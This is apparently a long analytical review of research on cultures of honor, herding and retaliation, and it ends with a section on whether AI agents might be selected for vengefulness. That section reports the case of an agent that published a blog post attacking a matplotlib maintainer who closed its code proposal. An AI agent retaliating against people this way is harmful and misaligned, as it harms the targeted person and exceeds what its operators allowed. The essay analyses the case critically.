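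In the modern data, Otto tested gossip across 272 regions in 46 countries, but could test revenge in only 184 regions in 31 countries. In those regions, honor beliefs one standard deviation stronger were associated with about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation more willingness to punish unfairness at one's own expense. Patience and reciprocity again had the predicted effects. In both datasets, societies that relied more on reputation also tended to use more revenge, though the estimates were often too imprecise to rule out chance.

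The measures overlap, which weakens the result for honor. Otto counts a people's folklore as honor-minded if it has many themes of revenge, anger and aggression and few of forgiveness, and finds that peoples with such folklore take revenge. The modern measure includes approval of violence and the death penalty, which is also close to approval of punishment.

The patience result is more informative, since nothing in how Otto measured patience makes it likely to correlate with revenge. It fits the idea that people retaliate to protect their future dealings, and is harder to explain if revenge is mostly a loss of temper. The reciprocity result seems to conflict with the simulation by Hernandez and colleagues, in which people who return favors also tend to return injuries. But that pattern concerns individuals within one society, and Otto compares whole societies, so both results could be true.

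Otto's model assumes that people hold honor beliefs and predicts how they will act. In the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, by contrast, strategies that stop working die out with their users, so honor lasts only as long as conditions favor it. If real honor beliefs can outlast those conditions, as Nisbett and Cohen thought they had in the South, people could keep taking revenge long after a reliable police force arrives.

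## How honor norms outlast the conditions that produced them

In most of the models, a taste for revenge lasts only as long as it protects the people who have it. Honor agents in Nowak and colleagues' simulation became rare once the police came more than half the time. By that logic, southern honor should have faded after working courts reached the backcountry, yet Nisbett and Cohen still found it in the 1990s. Either southern courts stayed weak enough for honor to remain useful, or something other than theft kept the norm going.

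### Scots-Irish counties two centuries later

In the 2014 version of the study of southern homicide, Grosjean used the 1790 census to find the share of Scots and Ulster Scots in 147 counties. No other census recorded where settlers came from until 1870. Grosjean then compared these shares with homicide arrests from 2000 to 2007, controlling for factors including income, education, inequality, race and slavery.

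Scots-Irish settlers made up about 7 percent of the population, and their share of the white population was similar in each region. In the North, counties that had more of these settlers do not have higher homicide rates today. In the Deep South (Virginia and the Carolinas in these data), each additional percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers is associated with 17 percent more homicide and 25 percent more homicide by whites. Comparing only counties in the same state reduces these figures to 12 and 18 percent.

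German settlers arrived at about the same time and for similar reasons, but left no such pattern. As a theory of honor would predict, robbery is mostly unrelated to Scots-Irish settlement, although one comparison finds more of it in the Scots-Irish counties of Delaware, Maryland and West Virginia. A bigger concern is that the main result depends on about 40 Deep South counties.

The effect is also too large to explain by descent alone. An extra percentage point of the Deep South's total population was about two points of its white population. If only the descendants of those settlers were unusually violent, and their share of the population stayed the same, they would have to kill at least 13 times as often as other whites to raise the white rate by 25 percent. In colonial records from New England and Virginia, the Scots-Irish were under 4 percent of the population and 18 percent of the killers,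 roughly five times everyone else's rate. So either other whites adopted the norm or these counties differ in ways the controls miss. An earlier version of Grosjean's paper concluded that other white settlers had adopted the Scots-Irish culture.

### Young counties with few newspapers

Grosjean attributes the difference between North and South to early institutions. One measure of those institutions is the age of the county, because a place had no sheriff, court or jail of its own until it became a county. The other is the number of newspapers per person in 1840, on the theory that newspapers help voters hold officials to account. In 1790, counties in the Deep South were on average about 20 years younger than those in the North, and they later had about a third as many newspapers per person.

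Scots-Irish settlement predicts more homicide only where these institutions were weak. In a hypothetical county with the lowest score on both measures, Grosjean estimates that an extra percentage point of Scots-Irish settlers is associated with 54 percent more homicide. In a county with the highest scores, the estimated association is negative. The theory does not predict that Scots-Irish settlers would make a well-governed county safer, so the model is probably unreliable at the extremes.

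Homicide was higher only where both the settlers and weak institutions had been present. Weak institutions alone had no clear effect. If violence were simply everyone's best response to bad courts, homicide should be higher wherever the courts used to be bad, regardless of who settled there.

Newspapers are a crude measure of how well sheriffs enforced the law, and Grosjean acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of these counties might have affected both their institutions and their homicide rates. The study also gives little support to the herding part of the argument. Counties with more sheep and hogs in 1840 do not have more homicide today, and the combination of livestock and Scots-Irish settlement matters only in the South, so Grosjean dropped herding from the main analysis.

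### What parents passed on

Grosjean suggests that parents kept teaching their children to fight back only where fighting back was still useful. Where courts settle disputes and protect property, a son gains little from violence and may go to prison for it, so parents have less reason to teach it.

Grosjean tested for this using the ancestry that people in more than 2,800 counties reported in the 2000 census. Counties with more residents of Scots-Irish ancestry had more homicide, but again only in the South. For killings by whites, the link appears in the border states but not in the Deep South, where it matters most to the theory. The link does appear in the Deep South in the smaller set of counties from the 1790 census.

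Surveys give more direct evidence about values. In the Deep South, people of Scots-Irish ancestry were more likely than others to own a gun and had less confidence in the Supreme Court and the federal government. These differences were about four times as large among people born before 1953 as among younger people, which is consistent with a fading family tradition. But many southerners own guns and distrust the federal government for reasons unrelated to honor, and these data include no direct observations of what parents taught their children.

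### Overestimating other men

A norm can also survive when most people privately dislike it but go along with it because they think everyone else approves. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Suppose that a man is insulted in a community where nobody owns anything worth stealing. He would lose 6 by fighting, and would lose 10 in standing if all his peers looked down on him for letting the insult pass. If he thinks that 70 percent of them would, he expects to lose 7 by walking away, so he fights. If only 45 percent actually would, he would have lost only 4.5 by walking away. His peers see the fight and conclude that he approves of fighting, which makes the next man more likely to make the same mistake.

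Vandello, Cohen and Ransom (2008), in *U.S. Southern and Northern Differences in Perceptions of Norms about Aggression*, tested whether male students in Kentucky, Florida and Illinois misjudged how aggressive their peers were. The students read about insults and estimated how likely they would be to punch the offender, and how likely other men at their university would be. Students in all three states thought other men were more aggressive than themselves, but the southerners overestimated other men's aggression by more.

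In a 2009 follow-up, *Men's misperceptions about the acceptability and attractiveness of aggression*, Vandello, Ransom and colleagues asked students at the University of South Florida to imagine that someone spilled a soda on them after a football game and then laughed at their university shirt. The men put their own chance of throwing a punch at 28 percent and other men's at 46 percent. Women's estimates were 30 and 36 percent. The study had only 30 men and 30 women, so the difference between the sexes could easily be due to chance.

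Some of these students may have flattered themselves by understating how readily they would hit someone. If so, their guesses about their peers could be closer to the truth than their answers about themselves. This objection is weaker for the regional difference, since a southern man should be less embarrassed than a northern one to admit that he would throw a punch.

The 2008 study also tested whether southerners encourage aggression in others more than northerners do, and found no evidence that they do. Yet southern men who watched a conflict were more likely than northern men to think that other people were encouraging it. These results suggest that southern men respond to pressure that is partly imaginary. No one followed the students to see whether those who misjudged their peers got into more fights.

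### Standing, manners and law

If men really lose standing by backing down, as in Friedman and Singh's model, the norm can last even among people who judge their peers correctly. A group may have begun penalizing timid men because of theft, but the penalty discourages backing down just as well after the thieves have gone.

Politicians had a lot of standing to lose. A politician who fought an opponent showed his followers that he valued his principles more than his life, according to C. A. Harwell Wells, whose view is cited in Jane Takes On History's *Dueling* (2024), a blog post on American duels. There is better evidence that modern southern men expect a penalty for letting an insult pass, as the insulted students in the hallway did, than that anyone imposes one. In the 2009 study, Vandello and colleagues found that men overestimate how much their peers disapprove of someone who doesn't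 respond to an affront.

Southern politeness may help sustain the norm too. A man who might have to fight over a rude remark has good reason to avoid making one. But if everyone hides annoyance, people can't easily tell when a joke has gone too far, so an argument can turn violent with little warning. Cohen, Vandello and colleagues (1999) found in *When You Call Me That, Smile!* that southerners watching a dangerous situation develop were less sensitive to signs of hostility than northerners. The researchers suggest that the norms of politeness and violence reinforce each other.

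Laws can also pass on a norm. Uskul and Cross list weaker gun control, more lenient domestic violence laws and greater tolerance of corporal punishment in schools among the southern practices that reflect the settlers' values. A boy whose teacher hits him for misbehaving learns that force is the right response to a wrong, whatever his parents believe. Showing that the laws keep the norm alive is harder, because voters who already hold honor values would also choose such laws.

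Broadstreet uses Fouka and Schläpfer's model to argue that honor norms may even prevent courts from improving. In a society that relies on revenge, a new court punishes the avenger as well as the original cheat. This weakens the threat that kept people honest, and cheating may increase for a while. In a society that deals with cheats by avoiding them, the same court adds another penalty for cheating. Honor societies therefore have less to gain from courts and can be expected to adopt them in fewer circumstances.

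If that happened in the South, the conditions that favored honor never fully disappeared, so there is less persistence to explain. Grosjean's data show little sign of it, since counties with more Scots-Irish settlers were no younger than others and had no fewer newspapers. But these settlers were a small minority and may not have had much influence over local government, while the model describes societies in which nearly everyone holds honor norms.

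### Useful, copied or inborn

These mechanisms fit more than one explanation of why honor norms exist in the first place. Linquist compares several explanations by working out what each predicts.

If honor norms spread because they help the people who hold them survive and have children (the functional explanation), they should be common among herders and rare among farmers. If people copy the norms from each other whether or not they are useful (the runaway explanation), herders and farmers should be about equally likely to have them, and the norms can survive where they do harm. If everyone inherits a tendency to defend a reputation, and local conditions determine how easily it leads to violence (the innate explanation), people who change their way of life should change their behavior soon afterward, because nobody has to teach them anything.

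Linquist ran a pilot test on 8,441 passages of ethnography about 18 peoples. The table shows what share of the passages dealt with three relevant subjects:

| Subject of the passage | Herders | Small-scale farmers | Intensive farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, quarrels and fights within the group | 34.5% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Social control, such as gossip and ridicule | 3.2% | 9.1% | 3.4% |
| Assault, slander and similar offenses | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.6% |

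Linquist rejects the runaway explanation because copying alone would not produce more quarreling among herders. The evidence that herders quarrel more is thin. Only five of the peoples were herders, and the p-values for the first two rows were about .05 and .06. The study compared the peoples on 18 subjects, so about one such result would be expected by chance. The third row was supposed to show the same pattern as the first but doesn't, although the paper's text says that herders scored highest.

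Even if the result is right, it mostly concerns how honor norms begin. Linquist accepts that copying could maintain a norm that first spread because it was useful, which is roughly what Nisbett and Cohen think happened in the South. A simple innate explanation has more trouble with the South, because if southern courts have worked well for generations and men still fight over insults, their tempers are not adjusting very quickly to local conditions.

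Linquist prefers a version of the functional explanation called cultural niche construction, in which many practices support the same temperament, so removing one makes little difference. In the main example, Saami parents spank children for fighting, but ethnographers still describe a lot of quarreling among adults. The theory also fits the South quite well, since gun ownership, elaborate manners and harsh school discipline could all support a readiness to fight. But it is hard to refute, because almost any mixture of practices is compatible with it. A better test would follow herders who had switched to farming and measure how long their old norms lasted, but Linquist's data didn't record when such changes happened.

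### Southern presidents in military disputes

If southern honor no longer depends on herding, it should affect decisions unrelated to herding. Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey looked for such an effect in foreign policy, in a chapter of Dafoe's *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012) and later in *Honor and War* (2016). They reasoned that a president who hates to back down should use force more readily, hold out longer, and win more often because the other side gives in first.

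The chapter examines 192 disputes between 1816 and 2001 in which the United States faced one other country and at least one side threatened, displayed or used military force. It classifies eleven of the presidents as southern, based mainly on where they grew up. Southern and other presidents got into disputes equally often, about 1.6 times a year. But under southern presidents, the United States was nearly twice as likely to use force and nearly three times as likely to win, and disputes lasted almost twice as long. This pattern resembles the behavior of the honor agents in the simulation by Nowak and colleagues, which rarely started fights but always fought back.

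Dafoe and Caughey tested whether chance could explain the difference by randomly reassigning the label "southern" among the presidents. Random labels produced differences at least this favorable to the theory only about 3 percent of the time. They were right to shuffle presidents rather than disputes, because one stubborn president can account for many disputes.

Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* objects that it is hard to generalize from 11 southerners. The shuffling test accounts for the small sample, but not for other possible differences between the two groups. Five of the 11 (Madison, Monroe, Jackson, Tyler and Polk) held office before 1850, when American foreign policy was very different. Dafoe and Caughey address this by matching southern presidents with similar non-southern ones, and report that the difference remains in many of the comparisons. They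 also note that foreign policy seldom decides elections and that three of the southerners took office only because a non-southern president had died.

A null result by Joshi is harder to dismiss. Dafoe reports that Joshi looked only at disputes in which the United States was the target, and found that southern presidents did not escalate further than others. Honor is supposed to matter most when the other side has given offense, so a difference should have been especially clear in those cases.

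The Vietnam War illustrates how honor might work in practice. Southern leaders in Congress were wary of getting involved, and Senator Richard Russell of Georgia warned that after committing the flag "there's no turning back". Once the fighting began, they became the firmest opponents of withdrawal. But the southern presidents are better evidence for southern honor than for its origin in herding. Dafoe traces that honor to the English cavaliers as well as the Scots-Irish, and Madison and Monroe came from Virginia planter families.

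### How quickly honor fades

The Scots-Irish of New England seem to have lost their honor norm. Colonial records show that they were more than twice as likely as other colonists there to kill or be killed. Today the northern counties they settled have no more homicide than others. Historians credit the courts and other impersonal institutions that developed in the North during the nineteenth century, but it is unclear whether the change took thirty years or a hundred.

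Grosjean estimates that the link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide in the South weakened by about 3.4 percent a year between 1980 and 2007, a rate that halves it every 20 years. It can't have weakened that fast since 1790, because it would then have been about 700 times as strong in 1790 as in 1980. So the decline must have begun, or sped up, much later.

Grosjean's estimate probably exaggerates how fast the honor norm is fading. She measured the link between Scots-Irish settlement and homicide in killings per 100,000 people, and the national homicide rate fell by more than 40 percent over the same years. The link would have shrunk even if Scots-Irish counties had stayed just as violent relative to the rest of the South.

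Behavior can change much faster than this once rules are enforced. Grosjean cites Fisman and Miguel's study of parking violations by United Nations diplomats, which found that a diplomat's home culture stopped mattering after enforcement began. But parking legally doesn't hurt a diplomat's standing at home, while a man who takes an insult to court may still look like a coward to his friends.

Dueling depended almost entirely on what other people thought. It had nearly died out in Britain by the mid-nineteenth century and faded in the American South in the decades after the Civil War. Broadstreet cites a 2020 study of American duels by Jensen and Ramey as evidence that revenge became rarer as the state grew stronger. State power can't be the whole explanation, because French and German gentlemen were still fighting duels in the early twentieth century, in countries with capable police.

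Changing attitudes among the audience for duels may have mattered more. If Allen and Reed are right that aristocrats dueled to show they could be trusted with political favors, duels lost much of their purpose wherever governments began to hire on merit. Ridicule could have had a similar effect. A gentleman risked his life to avoid looking like a coward, and once enough of his friends thought dueling was absurd, he could refuse a challenge without losing their respect.

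## Herding ancestry and armed conflict across the world

The American South is a single case, and herding is the part of its history with the weakest link to violence. If herding produces a taste for revenge, the descendants of herders should fight more than their neighbors elsewhere too. In *Herding, Armed Conflict, and a Culture of Honor* (2025), the economists Yiming Cao, Benjamin Enke, Armin Falk, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this with data from nearly every country. They report that the descendants of herders do have more conflict, mainly because their conflicts continue once they have started.

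Cao, Enke and colleagues (2021) compared folklore, conflict counts and survey answers in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, which already included the main estimate. The 2022 version, under the same title, added checks on weak states and on discrimination against herding peoples. The 2025 version added tests of when retaliation happens, of how observers described conflicts in Africa, and of whether seasonal migration explains the results. According to Enke's publication list, the *American Economic Review* has conditionally accepted the paper but not yet published it.

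### From an old atlas to living speakers

Herding dependence is the share of a society's traditional subsistence that came from animals taken out to pasture. Cao and colleagues calculate it from the Ethnographic Atlas, the anthropologist George Peter Murdock's record of how 1,265 societies lived before they industrialized. The atlas has enough information to score 1,127 of them. If a society's main animal was sheep, cattle, horses, reindeer, alpacas or camels, its score is the share of its subsistence that came from animals. If it mainly kept any other animal, such as pigs, its score is zero. The average score is 14 percent. About a third of the societies score below 5 percent, and only about one in twenty scores above 50 percent.

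The score measures herding rather than a culture of honor. It includes reindeer herding, so the language groups of Sweden average 56 percent and those of Kenya only 33 percent, even though the reindeer-herding Saami do not raise their children in a culture of honor.

Conflict databases record where people fought, but not which society in Murdock's atlas they descend from. So Cao and colleagues used Ethnologue, a catalog of more than 7,000 languages, to find out which language people speak in each place, and matched each language to a society in the atlas. They treated Yoruba speakers in Nigeria and Yoruba speakers in Benin, for example, as two groups. They gave both groups the herding score of the traditional Yoruba, but counted the conflicts in each group's territory separately. The main analysis compares groups only within the same country, so it compares the Yoruba of Nigeria with other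 Nigerians, who live under the same national government.

Because the score is assigned by language, it also follows people who migrate. Portuguese speakers in Brazil get Portugal's score, which makes sense for the descendants of settlers but not for the many Brazilians whose ancestors were African or Indigenous. The method also misses the case that inspired the theory, because it counts all English speakers in the United States as one group. The descendants of Scots-Irish herders in Carolina therefore have the same score as the descendants of farmers in Massachusetts.

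Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the matching works best where language and ethnicity coincide and people have moved little, as in much of Africa. They find that the link between herding and conflict is at least as strong there as in the rest of the world, which suggests that the result does not come from bad matches. They also cite Bahrami-Rad, Becker and Henrich, who found strong correlations between the atlas's entries and the same traits in modern surveys.

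### A tenth of a standard deviation

The conflict counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and cover every country except Syria from 1989 to 2016. An event is an organized group's use of armed force that killed at least one person. The database includes a pair of opponents only if fighting between them killed at least 25 people in at least one calendar year. Cao and colleagues call an event a civil conflict if soldiers, police or other agents of the government took part, and they leave out wars between countries.

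Most of these civil conflicts were small. Eighty-two percent lasted a single day, and the median death toll was two. Cao and colleagues give the example of a man who kills a police officer for wronging his family. The example helps show how honor could matter in a civil conflict, but the database requires an organized group and 25 deaths in a year, and a lone family would rarely meet those requirements.

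Within countries, one standard deviation more herding dependence (about 16 percentage points) goes with about a tenth of a standard deviation more conflict events. The estimate is similar for civil conflicts, other conflicts and the number of deaths. Cao and colleagues translate the estimate for conflict events into about 0.13 extra events per group over the whole period. That is right for a group with almost no conflict, but they measured conflict on a scale that is roughly logarithmic at high counts, so a group that would otherwise have had 20 events would have about 23.

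The estimate hardly changes when they control for nine other characteristics, including population density, ethnic divisions, rugged terrain, night-time lighting (a sign of economic development) and how much of the land people use for herding today. It also persists when they cap the highest herding scores at about 40 percent, so a few extreme herding societies can't be producing it.

Herding predicts how much conflict a group has better than it predicts whether the group has any. Between 1989 and 2016, 22 percent of the groups had a conflict event, and a group with one standard deviation more herding was about two percentage points more likely to have had one. Among groups with at least one event, the same difference in herding is associated with about a third more events.

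### After the first attack

To find out why, Cao and colleagues divided the data into years and checked whether each group had been in a conflict the year before. The table shows how strongly herding predicts conflict in each situation. The numbers are estimates for a people that lived entirely from herding compared with one that did none. They use the same scale as before, so they are mainly useful for comparing the two columns.

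| Conflicts | After a year without conflict | After a year with conflict |
|---|---|---|
| World, all | −0.01 | 1.64 |
| World, civil | −0.01 | 1.77 |
| World, other | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Africa, all | 0.13 | 1.62 |
| Africa, between local groups | 0.06 | 1.20 |

In the worldwide data, herding makes a large difference to the number of conflict events a group has after a year with conflict, but practically none after a year of peace. If a group with average herding dependence would have ten events in the year after one with conflict, a group one standard deviation higher would have about thirteen.

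In monthly data, the difference is largest in the month after a conflict and almost zero from the fourth month on. When Cao and colleagues used ten-day periods instead, it was largest in the first ten days and nearly gone after about 40. They connect this to Sarah Mathew's work on the Turkana, who strike back quickly so that the enemy knows which attack they are answering.

The 40 days describe how soon one attack follows another. A conflict can last longer than that, because each act of revenge can provoke another. Herding also predicts longer conflicts. Cao and colleagues split the groups that had conflicts by whether their longest one exceeded the median of three months. Herding strongly predicts having had a conflict longer than that, but has almost no connection with having had only shorter ones.

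The evidence that herders do not have more first attacks is weaker than it looks in the table. If herding affected only retaliation, it should not change a group's chance of having any conflict at all, because a group can't retaliate unless a conflict has already begun. Yet herding raises that chance by two percentage points over the 28 years. For conflicts without government agents, the increase is nearly three points, from an average of 14 percent, and is harder to attribute to chance. An increase of this size is about a tenth of a percentage point a year, which is too small for the yearly test to detect. Some of these apparent first attacks may have been retaliation for earlier attacks that happened before 1989 or killed too few people to enter the database.

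In Africa, a small difference remains even after a peaceful year. It is less than a tenth of the difference after a year with conflict, and depending on the controls, it may be due to chance. The African figures come from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which includes much smaller incidents and should therefore miss fewer first attacks.

Delayed revenge creates a similar problem. Feuds in Montenegro and Albania had long quiet intervals, and these data would show a man who waited two years to kill his brother's murderer as having started a conflict. If herders often waited that long, the difference after peaceful years should be larger than it is, so delayed revenge is probably too uncommon to matter much.

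### Whether the threat of revenge prevents attacks

Cao and colleagues find no sign that herders suffer fewer first attacks, as they should if a reputation for retaliation protected them better than other people protect themselves. They note that under subgame perfection, nobody would attack a people who were sure to strike back, so there would be no retaliation to observe. They suggest that attacks happen anyway because someone misreads a threat, or because a leader gains from an attack while other people bear most of the losses. Retaliation then follows, and herders end up with more conflict overall.

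In Nowak and colleagues' simulation, honor agents held back aggressors, but the global data can't show whether real herders do. Equal rates of first attacks could mean that the norm deters nobody, or that it deters a lot of people, because herds are easier to steal than crops and might otherwise attract many more attacks. Telling which is true would require comparing herders with and without the norm, but Cao and colleagues measured only how much each people's ancestors herded.

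The databases also leave out most of what the norm is supposed to prevent. A raid in which thieves take forty cows and kill nobody does not count as an event in the Uppsala data. A fierce reputation might save a family many animals without changing the number of deadly first attacks.

The harm is easier to see. Groups with more herding ancestry have longer conflicts and more deaths. A norm that prevented thefts could still do the people who live by it more harm than good if each attack it failed to prevent led to several more.

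### Attacks described as revenge

The timing test shows that fighting on a group's territory tends to follow earlier fighting there, but it doesn't show who attacked whom, so some later events could be the original attacker striking again. To look for revenge more directly, Cao and colleagues used ACLED's short event descriptions. In one, soldiers in Akot killed a young man from a herding community for looting, and a youth group then killed six policemen and four soldiers in retaliation.

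They searched about 130,000 descriptions for words related to punishment, retaliation and revenge, and found them in 1,973, or 1.5 percent. Since many descriptions are only a few words long, the true number is surely higher. They then sorted African language groups into those with no conflict, those with conflicts but no mention of revenge, and those with at least one mention. One standard deviation more herding raises the odds of having a revenge conflict, rather than no conflict, by nearly 50 percent. It raises the odds of having only other conflicts, rather than none, by about 3 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

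This contrast is less informative than it seems, because a group with more conflict events is more likely to have at least one with a recorded mention of revenge. If every event had a 1.5 percent chance of such a mention, a group with 10 events would have a 14 percent chance of at least one, and a group with 100 events would have a 78 percent chance. Herding groups have more events, so some of the contrast would appear even if each event were no more likely to involve revenge than those of other groups.

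A comparison of individual events avoids this problem. About 4 percent of the descriptions that mention herders or herding also mention revenge, compared with 1.4 percent of all descriptions. The difference remains after controlling for country, year, source and description length. For civil conflicts, it disappears when Cao and colleagues count words, but not when they use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify descriptions that explicitly refer to revenge. However, journalists and aid workers who expect herders to feud may be quicker to describe their violence as revenge.

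### Surveys, folktales and sixty societies

If norms of revenge cause these conflicts, people with herding ancestors should also say they are more willing to take revenge. The Global Preferences Survey asked about 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to punish someone for treating them unfairly, to punish someone for treating others unfairly, and to take revenge for a serious injustice, even if doing so left them worse off. The survey's designers had chosen these questions because people's answers matched what they did in experiments with real money.

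The survey didn't record respondents' languages, so Cao and colleagues gave each person the average herding score of the people in their region. A herding score one standard deviation higher is associated with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in an index combining the three answers. Men score higher than women on the index by about twice that amount. The link between herding and the index is much weaker than the one Otto found between honor beliefs and willingness to punish unfairness.

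The question about revenge gives the weakest result of the three, even though it is closest to the theory. The difference is about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and it could plausibly be due to chance once Cao and colleagues allow for similarities among people in the same country. Herding ancestry is more clearly connected with willingness to punish on behalf of others, although the herding argument gives no particular reason to expect this.

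Herders' descendants were also more likely to believe that other people have good intentions. Cao and colleagues suggest that people who live with the danger of revenge take special care not to wrong each other, but they admit they thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

Folklore provides evidence about the past. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin cataloged 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of what happens in a traditional tale. Cao and colleagues counted the concepts related to violence or revenge in the motifs of about 1,100 societies. They controlled for how much folklorists had published about each society, since a larger collection will contain more of everything. One standard deviation more herding is associated with 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations more of these concepts.

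Part of this result may have little to do with honor. The search for violence started from words that include "predator", "guard" and "defend", and herders have good reason to tell stories about guarding sheep from wolves. The full list of matching terms for violence, which Cao and colleagues printed in 2022, included "coyote", "habitat" and "nonviolent". The separate list for punishment and revenge is more relevant and also gives a positive result. A story about punishment could still be about a wise judge, so in 2025 Cao and colleagues had GPT-4o assess each motif in context, with similar results.

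They also used ratings of how acceptable violence was in 60 traditional societies, from 0 (disapproved of) to 3 (valued). The average was 2.3 for violence against other societies, 1.4 for violence within the society and 0.4 for violence within the local community. Herding societies were more accepting of violence, mainly against people outside the local community. The difference for violence within the local community was small and may have been due to chance. With only 60 societies, even the larger differences are not statistically significant at the usual threshold once controls are included.

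This pattern fits the collective defense of the Turkana better than the personal vengeance of the Sarakatsani or white Southerners. The conflict results may therefore have less to do with a man's personal standing than the phrase "culture of honor" suggests.

### Other explanations

Herding peoples differ from their neighbors in other ways that could explain their conflicts. For example, many governments have treated herders badly, which could give them reasons to rebel unrelated to honor. Cao and colleagues controlled for whether a group had been powerless or faced discrimination, and separately for religion, nomadic life, past slavery, climate and distance from the capital. The estimated link between herding and conflict stayed about the same.

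They also used a test by the economist Emily Oster, which estimates how strongly unmeasured factors would have to be related to herding to eliminate the result. Those factors would have to be at least four times as strongly related to herding as the nine main controls are. But the test assumes that the unmeasured factors resemble the measured ones. The nine controls may be a poor guide to them, because they raise the share of variation the model explains only from 29 to 32 percent.

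Cao and colleagues rely more on the timing. An omitted factor could explain their results only if it were common among herders, prolonged conflicts without starting them, and mainly produced conflicts over revenge. They leave readers to judge how plausible that is. One candidate is a shortage of mediators to end feuds, since herders who live far apart may have fewer chiefs or councils that both sides trust.

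Another possibility is that wars in herding areas are larger for some unrelated reason, such as open country where rebels can easily escape. The yearly test treats one killing in the previous year the same as a full-scale war, even though the war is much more likely to be followed by more fighting. The fade over 40 days doesn't rule this out, because fighting in any war tends to follow recent fighting.

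Cause and effect could also run the other way, if violent peoples were more likely to take up herding. In 2021 Cao and colleagues answered that herding depends mostly on the environment, citing a correlation of 0.59 between the land's suitability for herding and how much people herded. That correlation accounts for only about 35 percent of the variation, though errors in the old records probably hide some of the relationship. Dry land can also cause conflict directly, by making water and pasture scarce.

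By 2025 Cao and colleagues no longer relied on this argument. They point out that the suitability measure doesn't cover the Americas, so using it would remove more than a third of their sample. Its creators also built it by predicting the same ethnographic herding data from geography, so it may share that data's biases. Controls for temperature, rainfall and other geography reduce the herding estimate by about an eighth, which suggests that the environment explains a small part of the link.

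*Transhumant Pastoralism, Climate Change, and Conflict in Africa* (2025), by Eoin McGuirk and Nathan Nunn, offers the most specific rival explanation, one that doesn't require a culture of honor. Nunn also co-wrote the herding study. As Cao and colleagues summarize the paper, herders who move their animals with the seasons normally reach farmland after the harvest. When the rains fail, they have to arrive early, their animals trample or eat the crops, and the disputes that follow often turn violent.

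Cao and colleagues reply that these conflicts happen on farmers' land, while their study finds more conflict on the land of traditional herders. They also ran three tests. First, they separated peoples who migrated from those who stayed in one place and found that herding predicts conflict in both groups, although for settled herders the worldwide link with civil conflict is too weak to rule out chance. Second, they controlled for migratory herders in neighboring territories, measured in twelve ways, which made little difference. Third, they found the link both in and out of the growing season, whereas crop damage should matter mostly while crops are in the fields. They assumed that crops grow from April to September in the northern hemisphere and from October to March in the southern, which is too simple for places like Kenya that have two rainy seasons. Even so, crop damage seems unlikely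 to explain most of the results.

None of these tests is about enforcement. If herders took up revenge because no state protected their animals, the link between herding and conflict should be stronger among peoples who traditionally had no state. In 2022 Cao and colleagues tested this and found no difference. They welcomed the result because it meant that weak states were not driving their findings. But it is awkward for the theory, especially since Grosjean found that Scots-Irish settlement predicted homicide only where early institutions were weak. The measure may be too crude to settle the matter, because it records only whether a people had a state or a large chiefdom, and either might have done little to stop livestock theft.

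## Whether weak enforcement would select for retaliation among AI agents

The theft game needs only something worth stealing, a thief whom no court is likely to punish, and some way for thieves to find out who fights back. Groups of AI agents could meet all three conditions. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, chooses actions over many steps, often with access to tools, money or accounts. People use these agents to write code, shop and trade, and the agents increasingly deal with each other.

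The argument that these agents would come to favor retaliation has four premises:

1. Agents hold things that others can take, such as money, passwords, computing time or finished work.
2. No authority reliably punishes the taker.
3. Agents learn how others respond to being wronged, and choose their targets accordingly.
4. People keep, copy or further train the agents that do well.

If all four are true, agents known for striking back should lose less than others and become more common. Hammond and colleagues (2025) raised a broader version of this worry in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They list selection pressures as one of seven risk factors for groups of AI systems and suggest that competitive training could favor traits such as vengefulness, as evolution may have done in humans.

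### What revenge and insult could mean for software

The mildest response to a wrong is to stop dealing with the offender. An agent could also add the offender to a shared blacklist, feed it bad data, flood its servers with requests or attack it in public. Not all of these responses require a disposition to retaliate. Any sensible agent would refuse to trade with a known cheat, because refusing usually saves money at once. But paying for computing time just to harm the cheat is a loss unless other agents notice and behave better.

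An insult can matter even if it hurts no one's feelings. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a small wrong that takes almost nothing from the agent but reveals how it responds, such as paying its invoice one cent short or ignoring an agreed limit on requests. If the agent lets it pass, others may try something bigger, much as inmates test newcomers in Gambetta's account of prisons.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

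The best-documented case of apparent retaliation by a deployed agent began with a rejected code proposal, which is closer to an insult than a theft. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation that matplotlib requires the involvement of a human who understands any new code, so closing the proposal was routine. According to Willison (2026), the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for prejudice. The post also accused him of "gatekeeping".

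It is unclear how much of this was the agent's own doing. It ran on OpenClaw, a program that stores each agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considers two explanations. The owner may have ordered the attack, or written in the file that the agent should retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the file's default instructions, which include having opinions and being resourceful, may have led the agent to treat the refusal as an attack on its purpose.

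The second explanation warrants caution. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was clearly human. The owner of MJ Rathbun later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the owner didn't explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

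Selection would require attacks to make such agents more common, and one attack is not evidence of that, even if the agent acted alone. This attack didn't get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided they wouldn't have merged it anyway because the improvement was too fragile. The attack did have some effect on Shambaugh's reputation, since he estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. Nobody seems to have counted how many agents did nothing after their code was rejected, then checked whether maintainers became more lenient toward combative agents or whether other owners copied this one's personality file. Finding selection would require that work.

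### Users, developers and copied files

Users choose between agents partly by cost. If an agent spends money on revenge, its user can see the expense on that month's bill but has no record of the thefts that the revenge prevented. Users therefore probably select against retaliation, even where it would save them money overall.

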